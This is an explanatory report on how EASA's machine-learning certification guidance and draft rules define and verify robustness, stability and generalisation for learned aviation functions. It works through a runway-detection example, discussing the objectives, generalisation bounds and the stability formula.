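# Formal robustness properties in aviation guidance on certifying machine learning

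## How is machine learning approved for use in aviation?

Formal robustness properties are exact mathematical statements about how much a function's output can change when its input changes. They matter to aviation because companies want to use machine-learned functions in aircraft and air traffic control, where an authority must approve any safety-related function before anyone may rely on it. The established methods for checking aviation software assume that a programmer wrote down the rule that links input to output. In machine learning nobody writes that rule, because the function is produced by adjusting numerical parameters until they fit a set of examples. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is drafting rules to fill this gap, as is a joint group from two standards bodies, SAE International (committee G-34) and EUROCAE (working group WG-114).

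### Applicant, authority and assurance level

The applicant is the company asking for an approval, which may build aircraft, supply cockpit equipment or provide air traffic services. The applicant and the authority first settle which requirements apply. For each requirement, the applicant then proposes a means of compliance, which is a method the authority accepts for showing that the product meets the requirement, such as a flight test, an analysis or adherence to an industry standard. The applicant does the work and submits the evidence, and the authority decides whether it is enough. EASA publishes acceptable means of compliance for many of its rules. An applicant may use a different method, but must then persuade the authority that it is as good.

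The amount of evidence the authority requires depends on what would happen if the function failed. A safety assessment classifies failures by their worst effect and assigns each piece of software a matching assurance level. Level A is for software whose failure could cause the loss of the aircraft, level B for software whose failure would be hazardous, level C for major failures, level D for minor ones and level E for software with no effect on safety. Air traffic management has its own comparable scale.

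### How engineers check conventional software

The standard for airborne software is DO-178C, which the American body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE published in 2011 (the European edition is ED-12C). EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration recognise it as a means of compliance. An applicant must meet 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D.

Most of that work depends on tracing every line of code back to a requirement, and every requirement forward to code and tests. For example, a system may have to warn the pilots when the aircraft strays from its selected altitude. The engineers write a software requirement to raise the alert when measured and selected altitude differ by more than 200 feet for longer than one second. From that they derive low-level requirements detailed enough to code from (subtract, compare with 200, count the cycles), and a programmer writes a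 few lines for each. Testers try a difference of 199 feet, then one of 201. They also measure which parts of the code their tests have run. If no test has reached a piece of code, then a test or requirement is missing, or the code should not be there. At level C the tests must execute every statement. At level B they must also make every decision come out both true and false, and at level A they must also show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself.

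In aviation software, "robustness" means the extent to which software keeps operating correctly despite abnormal inputs and conditions. Testers send the altitude alerter a reading of 90,000 feet, or a value that is not a number. They force an arithmetic overflow, or make a calculation overrun its time slot. The requirements define which inputs are normal and which are abnormal.

In the machine-learning texts, "robustness" largely means how a learned network responds to small changes in its input, which differs from its meaning in DO-178C. For example, a network may respond quite differently to two camera images when one is only a shade darker than the other. The darker image isn't abnormal in the DO-178C sense, because every pixel holds a valid value. A company could therefore pass every DO-178C robustness test and have no evidence about how its network responds to such changes.

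### Why a learned network breaks the chain

A neural network for visual landing might find the runway in a camera image and return the positions of its four corners. EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean worked through a system of this sort as a test case. It is easy to write the top-level requirement that the returned positions must lie within a set number of pixels of the true ones. But nobody can write the low-level requirements that specify which combinations of pixel values make up a runway edge, and if they could, there would be little need for machine learning. Training sets the network's parameters, often millions of them, and no single parameter traces to a requirement.

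Code coverage also stops being informative. The program that runs a network mostly multiplies and adds in loops, so a single image executes nearly every statement. A test set of one image would therefore nearly meet the level C criterion.

In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) wrote that a flow-down of requirements may not fully capture the behaviour of a data-driven system, and that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and the learning process behind it. Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, the main guidance document so far, keeps the requirements-based approach for the system as a whole and replaces it with learning assurance only in the design layers that rely on learning. Learning assurance consists of planned, systematic activities that give adequate confidence that the applicant has found and corrected the errors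 in the learning process, and that the result meets its requirements, generalises to new data and is robust.

EASA limits the assurance levels at which it will accept this replacement. For supervised learning, where the training examples carry the correct answers, it will at first accept no level A or B items in the part of the system that holds the model. For unsupervised learning, where the examples carry no answers, it will accept only level D. EASA cites limited operating experience and the lack of means of compliance for some of the harder objectives at the highest levels. System designers can sometimes justify a lower level for one item because another, independent item backs it up, but EASA does not allow this for items in this part of the system.

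### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design running down the left side and integration and testing running up the right. EASA's learning assurance process looks like a W because the applicant goes down and up twice, once to train and check a model and once more to put it on the aircraft's computer and check it there. The process applies to the AI/ML constituent, EASA's term for a bounded group of hardware and software that contains at least one model together with the ordinary software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. The steps run in this order:

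1. Requirements and architecture management. The applicant writes the requirements for the constituent and defines the conditions in which it has to work.
2. Data management. The applicant collects, labels and checks the data, and divides them into a training set, a validation set and a test set.
3. Learning process management. The developers choose the type of model, the learning algorithm and the measures of performance before training begins.
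4. Model training. The algorithm fits the parameters to the training set, and the developers use the validation set to compare candidates.
5. Learning process verification. The developers evaluate the finished model on the test set, which training has not touched. This is the top of the first V.
6. Model implementation. Engineers convert the model so that it runs on the target computer, for instance by replacing 32-bit numbers with 8-bit ones.
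7. Inference model verification and integration. Engineers check the converted model and integrate it with the rest of the constituent.
8. Independent verification of data and learning. People other than the developers confirm that the data were fit for purpose throughout and that the learning steps did what they should.
9. Requirements verification. The applicant tests the constituent against the requirements from the first step, much as it would with conventional software.

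Any certification file therefore involves two models. Training ends at step 4 and produces the trained model. The conversion at step 6 turns this into the inference model, which runs on the aircraft. Evidence that the trained model has a property applies to the inference model only if someone shows that the conversion preserved that property.

The conditions in step 1 form the operational design domain (ODD), the operating conditions for which the applicant designs the constituent. The applicant specifies them as parameters with ranges and distributions. For the runway finder, these might include distance to the threshold, angle of approach, visibility and height of the sun. The permitted range of one parameter can depend on the value of another, so listing each range separately isn't always enough. In EASA's terms, the ODD refines the coarser operational domain of the whole system. It determines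 which data the applicant must gather and which data the system should monitor in service. EASA treats a correct and complete ODD as a precondition for good data sets, so mistakes in it affect all later steps.

### Functions, norms and formal properties

Mathematically, a network is a function *f* that takes an input *x* and returns an output *f*(*x*). If the runway camera delivers 512 by 512 grey pixels, *x* is a list of 262,144 brightness values between 0 and 255, and *f*(*x*) is a list of eight coordinates, two for each corner. The function is fixed after training because Issue 02 covers only models that the applicant has frozen by the time of approval, not systems that keep learning in service.

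A norm, written ‖·‖, measures the size of a change to an input. The maximum norm is the largest change in any single number in the input. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, like ordinary distance. The two norms can rank changes in opposite orders. Brightening every pixel of a 262,144-pixel greyscale image by one grey level is a change of size 1 in the maximum norm and 512 in the Euclidean norm. Altering only one pixel by 200 levels is a change of size 200 in both. The first change is smaller by the maximum norm but larger by the Euclidean norm, so a requirement about "small" changes must name the norm to have a fixed meaning.

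A formal property is a statement about all inputs in a set. For one stored image *x*₀ an applicant might specify:

for every *x* with ‖*x* − *x*₀‖ ≤ 2, ‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*₀)‖ ≤ 3,

with the maximum norm on both sides. In words: whatever anyone does to the pixels of this image, in any combination, as long as no pixel changes by more than two grey levels, no corner coordinate moves by more than three pixels. With whole-number brightness each pixel can take five values (fewer near black or white), so the set holds up to 5^262,144 images, a number about 183,000 digits long. Testing can only sample it. A formal method is a mathematical analysis that settles the statement for every member of the set, and it is sound if it never reports a property as true when it is false.

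Such a proof is local, meaning that it covers only images close to one particular image. It limits how far the output can move but doesn't show that the original output was correct. A network that returned the same eight coordinates for every picture would satisfy the property. The applicant still has to justify the choice of norm and the numbers 2 and 3. Low sun or a wet lens can shift pixels by far more than two grey levels.

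### The texts and their standing

Five texts bear on what an applicant has to specify. None of them is binding law.

| Text | Date | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 01 | December 2021 | Guidance, since replaced by Issue 02 |
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | March 2024 | Guidance |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | November 2025 | Draft rules |
| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | June 2026 | Proposed guidance |
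| ED-324/ARP6983 (EUROCAE and SAE) | In preparation | Draft industry standard |

Issue 01 dealt with systems that assist a human (Level 1 in EASA's classification, which is unrelated to assurance levels A to E). Issue 02 added Level 2, where the system can act by itself while a human oversees it and can override it. EASA says that Issue 02 is not definitive or detailed guidance and that following it does not guarantee approval. EASA may still apply the material to an individual project through a Certification Review Item, a document in which the agency and the applicant settle how to handle a particular point.

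EASA (2026) opened Proposed Issue 03 for comment until 12 August. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), symbolic AI and Level 3, "advanced automation", where the human may be remote or absent. EASA still called it a proposed issue in its September conference paper. The terms of reference for the formal rulemaking, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, name the older Issue 02 as the basis for the work, so the wording of Issue 02 matters more than its modest status suggests.

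EASA consults on a draft, called a Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA), before it issues an Opinion or a Decision, as its page *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* explains. Opinions go to the European Commission, which can turn them into binding regulations. EASA uses Decisions to adopt technical specifications and acceptable means of compliance on its own authority. In NPA 2025-07, it proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported on 10 September that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA's responses were still pending. EASA's annual programme, the *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026), schedules the Decision for 2027, so the specifications remain a draft as of December 2026.

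A second proposal would apply the general specifications to individual fields such as airworthiness and air traffic management. AINonline's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) gave 2026 as its date, and EASA had tentatively planned it for the first quarter, but that quarter passed without it. In September, Ryan still described it as upcoming, and no later announcement has been found. The delay matters because the first proposal leads only to a Decision, while the second should lead to an Opinion, which EASA had planned for 2026, and then to changes in binding regulations, planned for 2027. For the remaining fields, such as aerodromes, the plan puts the consultation in the last quarter of 2026 and the Opinion in 2028. The terms of reference list fourteen numbered regulations that EASA intends to amend over the whole task.

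ED-324/ARP6983 is a joint EUROCAE and SAE industry standard that was still being written when EASA published Issue 02. An industry standard becomes a means of compliance only once an authority recognises it, as EASA and the Federal Aviation Administration did with DO-178C. Until EASA adopts its own rules or recognises such a standard, an applicant with a learned function has to agree with the agency on the evidence for each project, starting from Issue 02.

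## Which robustness and stability properties does EASA ask for?

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, summarises EASA's concept papers. In this summary, robustness broadly means that a learned model maintains its performance under all foreseeable conditions. This includes resistance to small disturbances of the input, such as noise, and behaviour in adverse situations. All three authors work for companies that build aircraft or aircraft equipment, so they read EASA's papers as likely applicants for certification.

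The objectives in EASA's Issue 02 follow the same division. Model stability means that a small change in input causes only a small change in output. Robustness in adverse conditions means that the model behaves acceptably on rare, difficult or unexpected inputs. Alongside robustness, EASA names generalisation, which means that the model performs about as well on new data as it did in development. EASA also asks about learning-algorithm stability, which means that small changes to the training data should not greatly change the resulting model.

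Nine EASA objectives deal with robustness and stability. Those prefixed LM concern training and the trained model, and those prefixed IMP concern the inference model.

| Objective | What the applicant provides | Anticipated evidence | Who sets the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM-02 | Metrics and acceptable levels for robustness and stability | Planning documents | Applicant |
| LM-04 | Generalisation bound with figures | Learning theory or a large test set | Applicant; no official figure |
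| LM-11 | Analysis of learning-algorithm stability | Effects of changed data, random starting values and training settings | Nobody named |
| LM-12 | Verification of model stability over the whole ODD | Cases with realistic input disturbances | Applicant, through LM-02 |
| LM-13 | Verification of robustness in adverse conditions | Difficult, out-of-distribution and adversarial test cases | Applicant, through LM-02 |
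| LM-14 | Check of the LM-04 bound | Results on the test set | Applicant, through LM-04 |
| LM-16 | Confirmation that verification of the trained model is complete | Reviews and coverage analysis | No figure for stability |
| IMP-09 | Verification of the inference model's stability | Same cases as LM-12 | Not stated separately |
| IMP-10 | Verification of the inference model's robustness in adverse conditions | Fewer kinds of case than LM-13 | Not stated separately |

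EASA expects to refine the evidence column's entries for LM-04, LM-13, LM-14 and IMP-10 with results from Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), a European research project on generalisation, data quality and robustness. It does not say this about the entries for the stability objectives LM-11, LM-12 and IMP-09.

### Metrics and acceptable levels

Under LM-02, the applicant should write down, before training starts, how it will measure the model's robustness and stability and which results it will accept. EASA leaves both choices to the applicant because the right levels generally depend on the use. For stability, it adds only that the size of the disturbance should be representative of the ODD.

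The ODD of the runway finder from the previous section can include properties of the camera, and EASA mentions brightness, contrast and blur from vibration as examples. If measurements show that camera noise changes a pixel by at most two grey levels, the applicant can use that bound as the input side of a stability requirement. The output side has to come from the task. If the guidance function needs every coordinate to within five pixels, and the network is within two pixels of the truth on undisturbed images, then noise may move a coordinate by three more. An applicant can defend a three-pixel limit derived this way, but would show very little by measuring how far the corners move and declaring that figure acceptable.

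LM-02 doesn't rule out the weaker approach, so the quality of the limit depends on what EASA accepts in each project. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA has already applied the concept-paper objectives to the first applications from several manufacturers, using case-by-case documents such as Certification Review Items. Werner, Christensen and colleagues note in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that EASA does not specify the tools and processes for meeting its objectives. Two companies with nearly identical landing aids could therefore agree with EASA on different norms and limits, and their results would not be directly comparable.

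### Generalisation bounds

Under LM-04 the applicant should provide a generalisation bound, a probabilistic limit on the gap between the error measured in development and the error in operation. EASA writes the gap as

*G* = ‖*E*_out − *E*_in‖,

where *E*_in is the error on the training data and *E*_out the expected error in operation. The bound then has the form

P(*G* < ε) > 1 − δ,

where ε is the largest gap the applicant will tolerate and δ the probability that the bound fails. The probability runs over the training sets of the same size that the applicant might have happened to collect.

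For the runway finder, the applicant could count an output as an error if any coordinate is more than five pixels off. Suppose the network makes errors on 1% of the training images, and the applicant has a bound with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.01. The applicant can then state with 99% confidence that the network will make errors on fewer than 2% of images in operation.

Such a bound is difficult to obtain. EASA gives a classical formula from statistical learning theory as an example:

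*G* < √[(*d* · ln(2*N*/*d*) + ln(1/δ)) / *N*],

where *N* is the number of training examples and *d* is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a family of models is. For models with yes/no outputs, it is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the family can produce every possible pattern of answers. For common neural networks it is roughly the number of parameters or more. With *d* and *N* both at one million, the formula gives a limit of 0.83, and a gap of up to 83 percentage points is no assurance at all. To bring the limit down to 0.01, the applicant would need about 124 billion training images. EASA acknowledges that bounds for large models are often too loose unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of data. It mentions model compression as one way to tighten them and does not exclude sharper bounds in the foreseeable future.

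In the meantime, EASA points to bounds on the gap between the error on the test set and the error in operation. The applicant can obtain these bounds in the testing phase, and they do not depend on the model's complexity. Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of test images needed as ln(2/δ) / (2ε²), which is about 26,500 for the same ε and δ. Safety requirements are often stricter. To show with 99% confidence that the model fails on fewer than one image in 100,000, the applicant would need about 460,000 test images with no failures.

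These numbers hold only if the test images are independent of one another and follow the same distribution as images in service. A camera running at 30 frames per second records 26,500 images in about a quarter of an hour, but successive frames are almost identical and carry far less information than independent ones. EASA also notes that if developers change the data or the training settings after a poor test result, they may have to collect a new independent test set.

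Under the follow-up objective, LM-14, the applicant verifies the anticipated bound on the test set. If the bound came from that test set, this check adds nothing unless the applicant has held back a second test set. EASA does not say whether it expects applicants to hold one back.

Bezzecchi and colleagues expect applicants to meet LM-04 by combining extensive testing with theoretical analysis to show that the model will not fail on new inputs. A generalisation bound cannot show this, because it limits only the average error. If low sun accounts for 0.5% of the images in operation, the runway finder could fail on every one of them and still stay below its 2% limit. An applicant therefore also needs evidence about particular regions of the ODD.

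### Stability of the learning algorithm

LM-11 concerns how much incidental differences in training affect the resulting model. EASA lists replaced data points, added noise and labelling errors in the training set as possible causes of instability. It also lists the random starting values of the parameters, the optimisation method and the tuning of hyperparameters, which are settings that the developers choose.

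Developers of the runway finder could examine this by training twenty networks, each with 1% of the images swapped, a few corners mislabelled and different random starting values. They would then run all twenty on the same test images. If the outputs agree to within a pixel, these changes made little difference, but if they are 15 pixels apart on some images, the answers on those images depended partly on chance.

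EASA sets no limit on this spread. Under LM-02 the applicant defines acceptable levels for the stability of the *model*, and LM-11 requires only an analysis. As LM-11 is worded, an applicant could report a spread of 15 pixels and satisfy the objective. In supervised learning the applicant must also define an acceptable level for variance, a related quantity, and this might impose a limit. But under LM-08 EASA measures variance as the statistical variance of the in-sample error, and doesn't say whether that means the spread over images for one network or over retrained networks. Only the spread over retrained networks would provide information about the learning algorithm.

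Only one of the twenty networks will fly, and the training process can't affect it once the applicant has frozen it. The analysis is still useful for judging whether to expect similar behaviour if the applicant later retrains the network for a new camera. It can also support LM-04, because an algorithm whose result hardly depends on any single training example provably has a small generalisation gap.

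### Stability over the whole operating domain

Under LM-12 the applicant should verify the stability of the trained model over the whole ODD. EASA anticipates verification cases with disturbances that are likely in service, such as sensor noise. The verification cases should include nominal cases, singular points, edge cases and corner cases.

Engineers usually call a situation an edge case when one operating parameter has a rare or extreme value, and a corner case when several have rare values at once. A singular point is where a function behaves irregularly, for instance because a formula divides by zero. For the runway finder, a sun just above the horizon is an edge case, and a low sun together with the poorest permitted visibility is a corner case. The runway seen from the height of its own surface would be a singular point, because its outline collapses into a line. Testers could take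 images from all these situations, add many noise patterns of up to two grey levels and measure how far the detected runway corners move.

EASA does not define what it means to cover the whole ODD. For performance, the completeness check in LM-16 includes a countable criterion, which is that the evaluation should cover all pairs of ODD parameters. Suppose the runway finder has four parameters (distance, approach angle, visibility and height of the sun) and the testers divide each range into ten bands. There are 10,000 combinations of bands, but pairwise testing needs only 100 well-chosen scenarios to include every pairing of bands from any two parameters at least once. The criterion still depends on how finely the testers divide the ranges, which EASA leaves open.

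For stability, LM-16 contains only a general item on coverage of the whole ODD. This could mean testing the same 100 scenarios, all 10,000 combinations, or every possible image, which no test campaign could cover. These readings require very different amounts of testing, so an applicant would be wise to agree on one with the agency before planning its tests.

### Adverse conditions

LM-13 covers the trained model's robustness in adverse conditions. EASA again anticipates tests at singular points and on edge or corner cases within the ODD, such as snow and fog for computer vision. It adds adversarial cases and out-of-distribution cases, which are inputs unlike the data the applicant designed the model for.

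A night image would be out of distribution for a runway finder meant only for daylight. In machine-learning research, an adversarial image is usually one with an added pattern, often too faint to notice, that is calculated to make the network go wrong. EASA uses a broader description that covers any case that does not derive from the requirements but may affect the expected behaviour, so a taxiway that resembles a runway could also qualify. EASA considers formal methods promising for this objective, although so far limited to local evaluations. It also suggests that the applicant could use optimisation tools to search for adversarial inputs, add them to its data and retrain the model. Retraining produces a different model, so the applicant would have to repeat its verification.

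Singular points, edge cases and corner cases appear under both LM-12 and LM-13, and EASA doesn't explain how the two verifications differ on them. A sensible reading is that LM-12 is about how much the output changes and LM-13 is about whether it is correct. Suppose the runway finder puts the corners 40 pixels off in a foggy image and keeps them there whatever noise the testers add. It is then stable but not robust. If it finds the corners correctly in the fog, but a trace of noise throws them off by 40 pixels, it is unstable even though its answer on the original image was acceptable. The applicant could use the same images for both objectives but would have to measure change and error separately. Another possible reading is that LM-12 covers small disturbances and LM-13 large ones, but someone would then have to set the boundary between them.

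The applicant partly decides whether these tests include fog. EASA allows the ODD to be narrower than the operational domain of the whole system, so that it covers only conditions in which the model meets its requirements. If the runway finder performs badly in fog, the applicant can take fog out of the ODD. LM-12 then no longer applies to foggy images, which become out-of-distribution cases under LM-13. The hazard remains, because the aircraft may still meet fog. The AI/ML constituent now has to recognise fog and withhold its answer, and under objective DA-02 the applicant must write requirements for monitoring the ODD and detecting such inputs.

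It is less clear what counts as acceptable behaviour by the model itself. The runway finder returns eight coordinates for any image, including one of open sea. If a separate monitor inside the constituent rejects the image, the pilot is safe, but a test of the model alone under LM-13 would still record eight meaningless numbers. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, raised a similar concern about complete systems in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, warning that at the limits of the ODD an AI-based system may stop giving answers, or may give made-up ones without telling the user. An applicant could avoid the difficulty by writing its LM-02 criteria so that rejection by the monitor counts as acceptable, although LM-13 refers only to the trained model.

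### The inference model and the completeness checks

After converting the model to run on the aircraft's computer, the applicant verifies its stability and robustness again. IMP-09 lists the same cases as LM-12. For IMP-10, the counterpart of LM-13, EASA lists only out-of-distribution cases and edge or corner cases within the ODD. It does not mention singular points or adversarial cases, and it leaves out the remarks on formal methods.

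The absence of adversarial cases matters because conversion can slightly shift the runway finder's output on every image. The inference model may then fail on an image that the trained model only just handled correctly. Under another objective, IMP-06, the applicant should verify that the conversion has not adversely altered the model's defined properties. This covers adversarial cases only if the applicant has defined resistance to adversarial inputs as one of those properties.

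The completeness checks also differ. For the trained model, LM-16 includes the correctness of test procedures and results, coverage of the requirements, coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters for performance, and coverage of the whole ODD for stability. EASA's corresponding list for the constituent, under IMP-12, has no item on stability. Neither list has an item on adverse conditions, although the general item on requirements would cover any robustness requirement the applicant had written down.

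Some of these differences may be editing errors. EASA prints the same introductory paragraph, about the trained model, before both LM-16 and IMP-12, and it doesn't fit the latter. Still, an applicant who followed the IMP-10 list literally would run no adversarial tests on the model installed on the aircraft. Running the LM-13 cases on both models is safer and takes little extra work once the images exist.

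### Variation with assurance level

EASA adjusts its objectives to the risk of the application. Levels A and B are excluded for now, so the robustness objectives matter mainly for functions at level C and below. The US Federal Aviation Administration has also started with functions of low criticality. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Because it is a level D function, the company and the authority could work out what new evidence a learned function needs without much risk to flights. Collins submitted the network's design and ODD, an account of its data and training, and test results.

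The assurance level also affects the data behind the robustness evidence. EASA expects strict independence between the data sets for constituents of higher criticality, but might accept some overlap between the test set and the others for those of low criticality. Elsewhere in Issue 02, it writes that the test set in safety-related applications should share no data points with the training and validation sets. These statements are hard to reconcile for a level D function, which is safety-related but of low criticality. Overlap directly affects LM-14 because a network tends to do better on images it has trained on, which makes the measured error smaller than the error in service.

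EASA accepts only level D items for unsupervised learning, and one reason it gives is the difficulty of meeting LM-04 and LM-14. Without correct answers in the data, the applicant cannot count errors and so cannot bound them. As a partial remedy, EASA has the applicant label the test set. It also allows the applicant to label the data, train a supervised model that mirrors the unsupervised one, and use that model to support some of the objectives.

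### Changes between the issues and in the draft rules

In Issue 01, EASA's list of machine learning challenges included elaborating "pertinent guarantees on robustness" and on the absence of unintended function. In Issue 02, EASA dropped the word "guarantees" and wrote of ensuring robustness instead. It also changed "unintended function" to "unintended behaviour" and added the handling of uncertainties particular to machine learning. These changes deserve little weight because they are in an introduction rather than an objective. But the milder wording fits the evidence that EASA anticipates in Issue 02, which is mostly test cases.

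EASA's consultation draft of Issue 02 covered only supervised learning, with other kinds to be added later. The final version also covers unsupervised learning, which changed the scope of several robustness objectives. In LM-02, the acceptable levels for bias and variance now apply only to supervised learning. EASA also warns that applicants may find the generalisation objectives harder to satisfy without labelled data.

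EASA's announcement of Proposed Issue 03 mentions no change to the robustness or stability objectives. However, that issue adds reinforcement learning, which does not fit LM-04 as written in Issue 02. The formulas there assume a fixed set of examples drawn from the input space, but when a model learns by trial and error, its own actions partly determine which inputs it receives.

EASA's summary of the draft rules in NPA 2025-07 refers to Chapter III, Section 2 of the EU's AI Act, the law to which the draft responds. That section includes Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. EASA told Halldale that technical robustness is a key element of the proposed framework, which includes processes for verifying performance and robustness and for monitoring the system in service. Organisations would have to define measurable performance indicators and detect deviations from them. EASA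 also said the proposals address behaviour on data from outside the intended operational domain, which corresponds to the out-of-distribution part of LM-13.

The regulatory affairs team at the training company CAE told Halldale that the requirements are high-level and technology-independent. If so, applicants or industry standards would still have to supply specific metrics and limits. EASA said it would initially limit the criticality of AI systems, as it does in Issue 02. According to AINonline, the proposal also allows "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas".

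The European Cockpit Association told Halldale that authorities should certify AI systems to the same standards as any other aviation system. That demand makes sense for safety levels, and EASA also intends to maintain the current level of safety. But the tests can't be the same, because those in DO-178C miss how a neural network responds to small changes in valid inputs.

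## What does EASA's stability formula settle?

For most of the robustness and stability properties in its objectives, EASA uses words alone. Model stability is an exception. In the list of definitions at the back of Issue 02, EASA writes that it means keeping the model's input-output relations under small perturbations, and gives the formula

‖*x*′ − *x*‖ < δ ⇒ ‖*f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*)‖ < ε,

where *x* and *x*′ belong to the input space *X*, and δ and ε are positive numbers. In words: if two inputs are less than δ apart, the outputs are less than ε apart. (The same letters have other meanings in LM-04.)

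EASA names no source for the definition. It probably comes from *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (CoDANN), the 2020 report in which EASA and Daedalean examined a visual landing system. In Issue 02, EASA cites section 6.4.1 of that report for the related idea of learning-algorithm stability, and EASA (2021) wrote that its first machine-learning guidance used findings from both its projects with Daedalean. When EASA published CoDANN, it said that the work rested on certain assumptions and one specific use case, and that the guidelines still had to be generalised. The formula suits a network that returns coordinates but is a poor fit for some other networks.

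### What the applicant has to fill in

The formula is not a meaningful requirement until someone fixes δ and ε. If it were enough that *some* pair of numbers works, every runway finder would pass, because two positions in a picture 512 pixels wide are always less than 512 pixels apart. Fixing ε alone doesn't help much, because an ordinary neural network is a continuous function, and a continuous function on a closed, bounded set of inputs always has a δ that works. That δ may be a millionth of a grey level. The applicant therefore has to commit to both numbers in advance, as LM-02 provides.

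The "less than" sign in the formula matters when inputs are whole numbers. With δ = 2 in the maximum norm, the formula covers changes of at most one grey level per pixel. To cover changes of two levels, the applicant has to choose a larger δ, such as 2.5.

The formula also leaves the choice of norm open. According to *NN Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (2024), researchers often represent perturbations as balls in a norm, meaning all inputs within a fixed distance of a given one. This is more natural for pixels, which all have the same unit, than for a network that predicts landing distance from weight, wind and temperature, where a single δ would have to apply to tonnes, knots and degrees. Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, instead lets the inputs vary by 5% of their value. Percentages remove the units but depend on where each scale has its zero. For example,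 5% of 20 °C is one degree, while 5% of the same temperature in kelvin is almost fifteen. A norm also treats increases and decreases alike. Researchers at the University of York describe an asymmetric test with separate limits for each, which would suit a sensor that tends to read low.

EASA's one constraint is that the disturbance should be representative of the ODD. This restricts δ but not ε, the norm or the choice of inputs. The constraint also depends on how well the ODD is defined, and Werner and colleagues built their framework for defining ODDs because developers had no further guidance on how to do it.

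### Every pair of inputs, or chosen points?

EASA states that *x* and *x*′ belong to *X* but doesn't say whether the implication must hold for all of them. A mathematician would normally read it as covering every pair, and LM-12 supports that reading because it calls for stability over the whole ODD. The verification literature mostly uses a local version, in which *x* comes from a chosen list of inputs and only *x*′ varies. For example, *Proving Neural Network Robustness*, a guide to Vehicle, a language for specifying properties of networks, defines a small ball around every image in the data set and requires that the classification not change much inside it.

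*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) is more explicit about the related question of how close a converted model must stay to the original. It gives one condition "for all *x*" and a weaker one that holds only on average over the inputs expected in operation. A few more symbols would have made the stability formula equally clear.

For images, the all-pairs reading can contradict accuracy. With the maximum norm, δ = 2.5 and ε = 3, the formula requires a detected corner to move by less than three pixels whenever no pixel changes by more than two grey levels. Any image can be turned into any other in at most 128 such changes, so the corner positions the network returns for any two images must be less than 384 pixels apart. But a runway corner may lie 400 pixels further to the right in one photograph than in another. A network accurate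 to five pixels on both must return positions at least 390 pixels apart, so it cannot satisfy the formula for every pair of pixel arrays.

An applicant could avoid this problem by restricting *X* to images that can really occur, because most of the images along those 128 steps are blends of two photographs, which no camera in the ODD would record. But nobody can specify that set exactly, for much the same reason that nobody can specify which pixels make up a runway edge. The all-pairs reading is more practical for networks with a few numerical inputs. Applicants whose networks take camera images will probably have to argue from chosen points.

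### Lipschitz constants

One way to establish the formula for every pair at once is to find a Lipschitz constant, a number *K* that caps how fast the output can change:

‖*f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*)‖ ≤ *K* · ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ for all *x* and *x*′ in *X*.

The stability formula holds if *K*δ ≤ ε. Suppose the landing-distance network has *K* = 25 metres per tonne when only the weight varies, and the crew enters a weight that is wrong by less than 0.4 tonnes. The predicted distance then changes by less than 25 × 0.4 = 10 metres, whatever the weight.

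The difficulty lies in finding a *K* that is small enough to be useful. Consider a toy network with two internal units,

*f*(*w*) = max(0, 50*w*) − max(0, 30*w*),

where *w* is the weight in tonnes. For positive weights this is simply 20*w*, so the smallest valid *K* is 20 and an error of 0.4 tonnes shifts the answer by at most 8 metres. An analysis that bounds the two terms separately misses the cancellation. It adds 50 and 30 to get *K* = 80, and 80 × 0.4 = 32 metres. If ε is 10 metres, the network satisfies the requirement but the cruder calculation can't prove it. In a deep network such losses can multiply from layer to layer.

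Having a Lipschitz constant is also a stronger condition than the formula. If the software rounds the landing distance to whole metres, the output jumps by a metre between weights arbitrarily close together, so no finite *K* exists. The formula with ε = 10 can still hold despite these jumps.

### Stable and wrong

The network with one fixed answer from the first section satisfies this formula too, for every pair of inputs and every choice of δ, ε and norm. A network with a less obvious fault can also satisfy it. If a runway finder puts every corner 40 pixels too far left, the error cancels when one output is subtracted from another, so the network is exactly as stable as a correct one. Cima and colleagues treat a model as an approximation of a true function. Correctness is then closeness to that function, but the formula refers only to the model *f*.

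Stability can even force errors. Imagine a network that reports the height of the ground beneath an aircraft from its position. At a cliff edge the ground drops by 10 metres between two positions a metre apart. The applicant has chosen δ = 3 metres, to allow for positioning error, and ε = 2 metres. Write *h* for the true height. By the triangle inequality,

|*h*(*x*′) − *h*(*x*)| ≤ |*h*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*′)| + |*f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*)| + |*f*(*x*) − *h*(*x*)|.

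The left side is 10 and the middle term on the right is less than 2, so the model's errors at the two positions add up to more than 8 metres, and at least one of them exceeds 4 metres. In general, the larger error exceeds half the difference between the true change and ε. An applicant who sets a tight ε without checking the terrain can therefore rule out every accurate model.

A wider ε would remove the contradiction, but if the position may be off by three metres, no function of that position can be right on both sides of the edge. A cautious designer would have the system report the higher ground until the aircraft is safely past the cliff. That output still drops by 10 metres, a little further out, so it also breaks the formula. An output that sloped down gradually over 15 metres or more would comply. It would be wrong by more than 4 metres in places, but always in the safe direction.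 The formula limits only how much the output can change, regardless of which errors are dangerous.

### Labels and class boundaries

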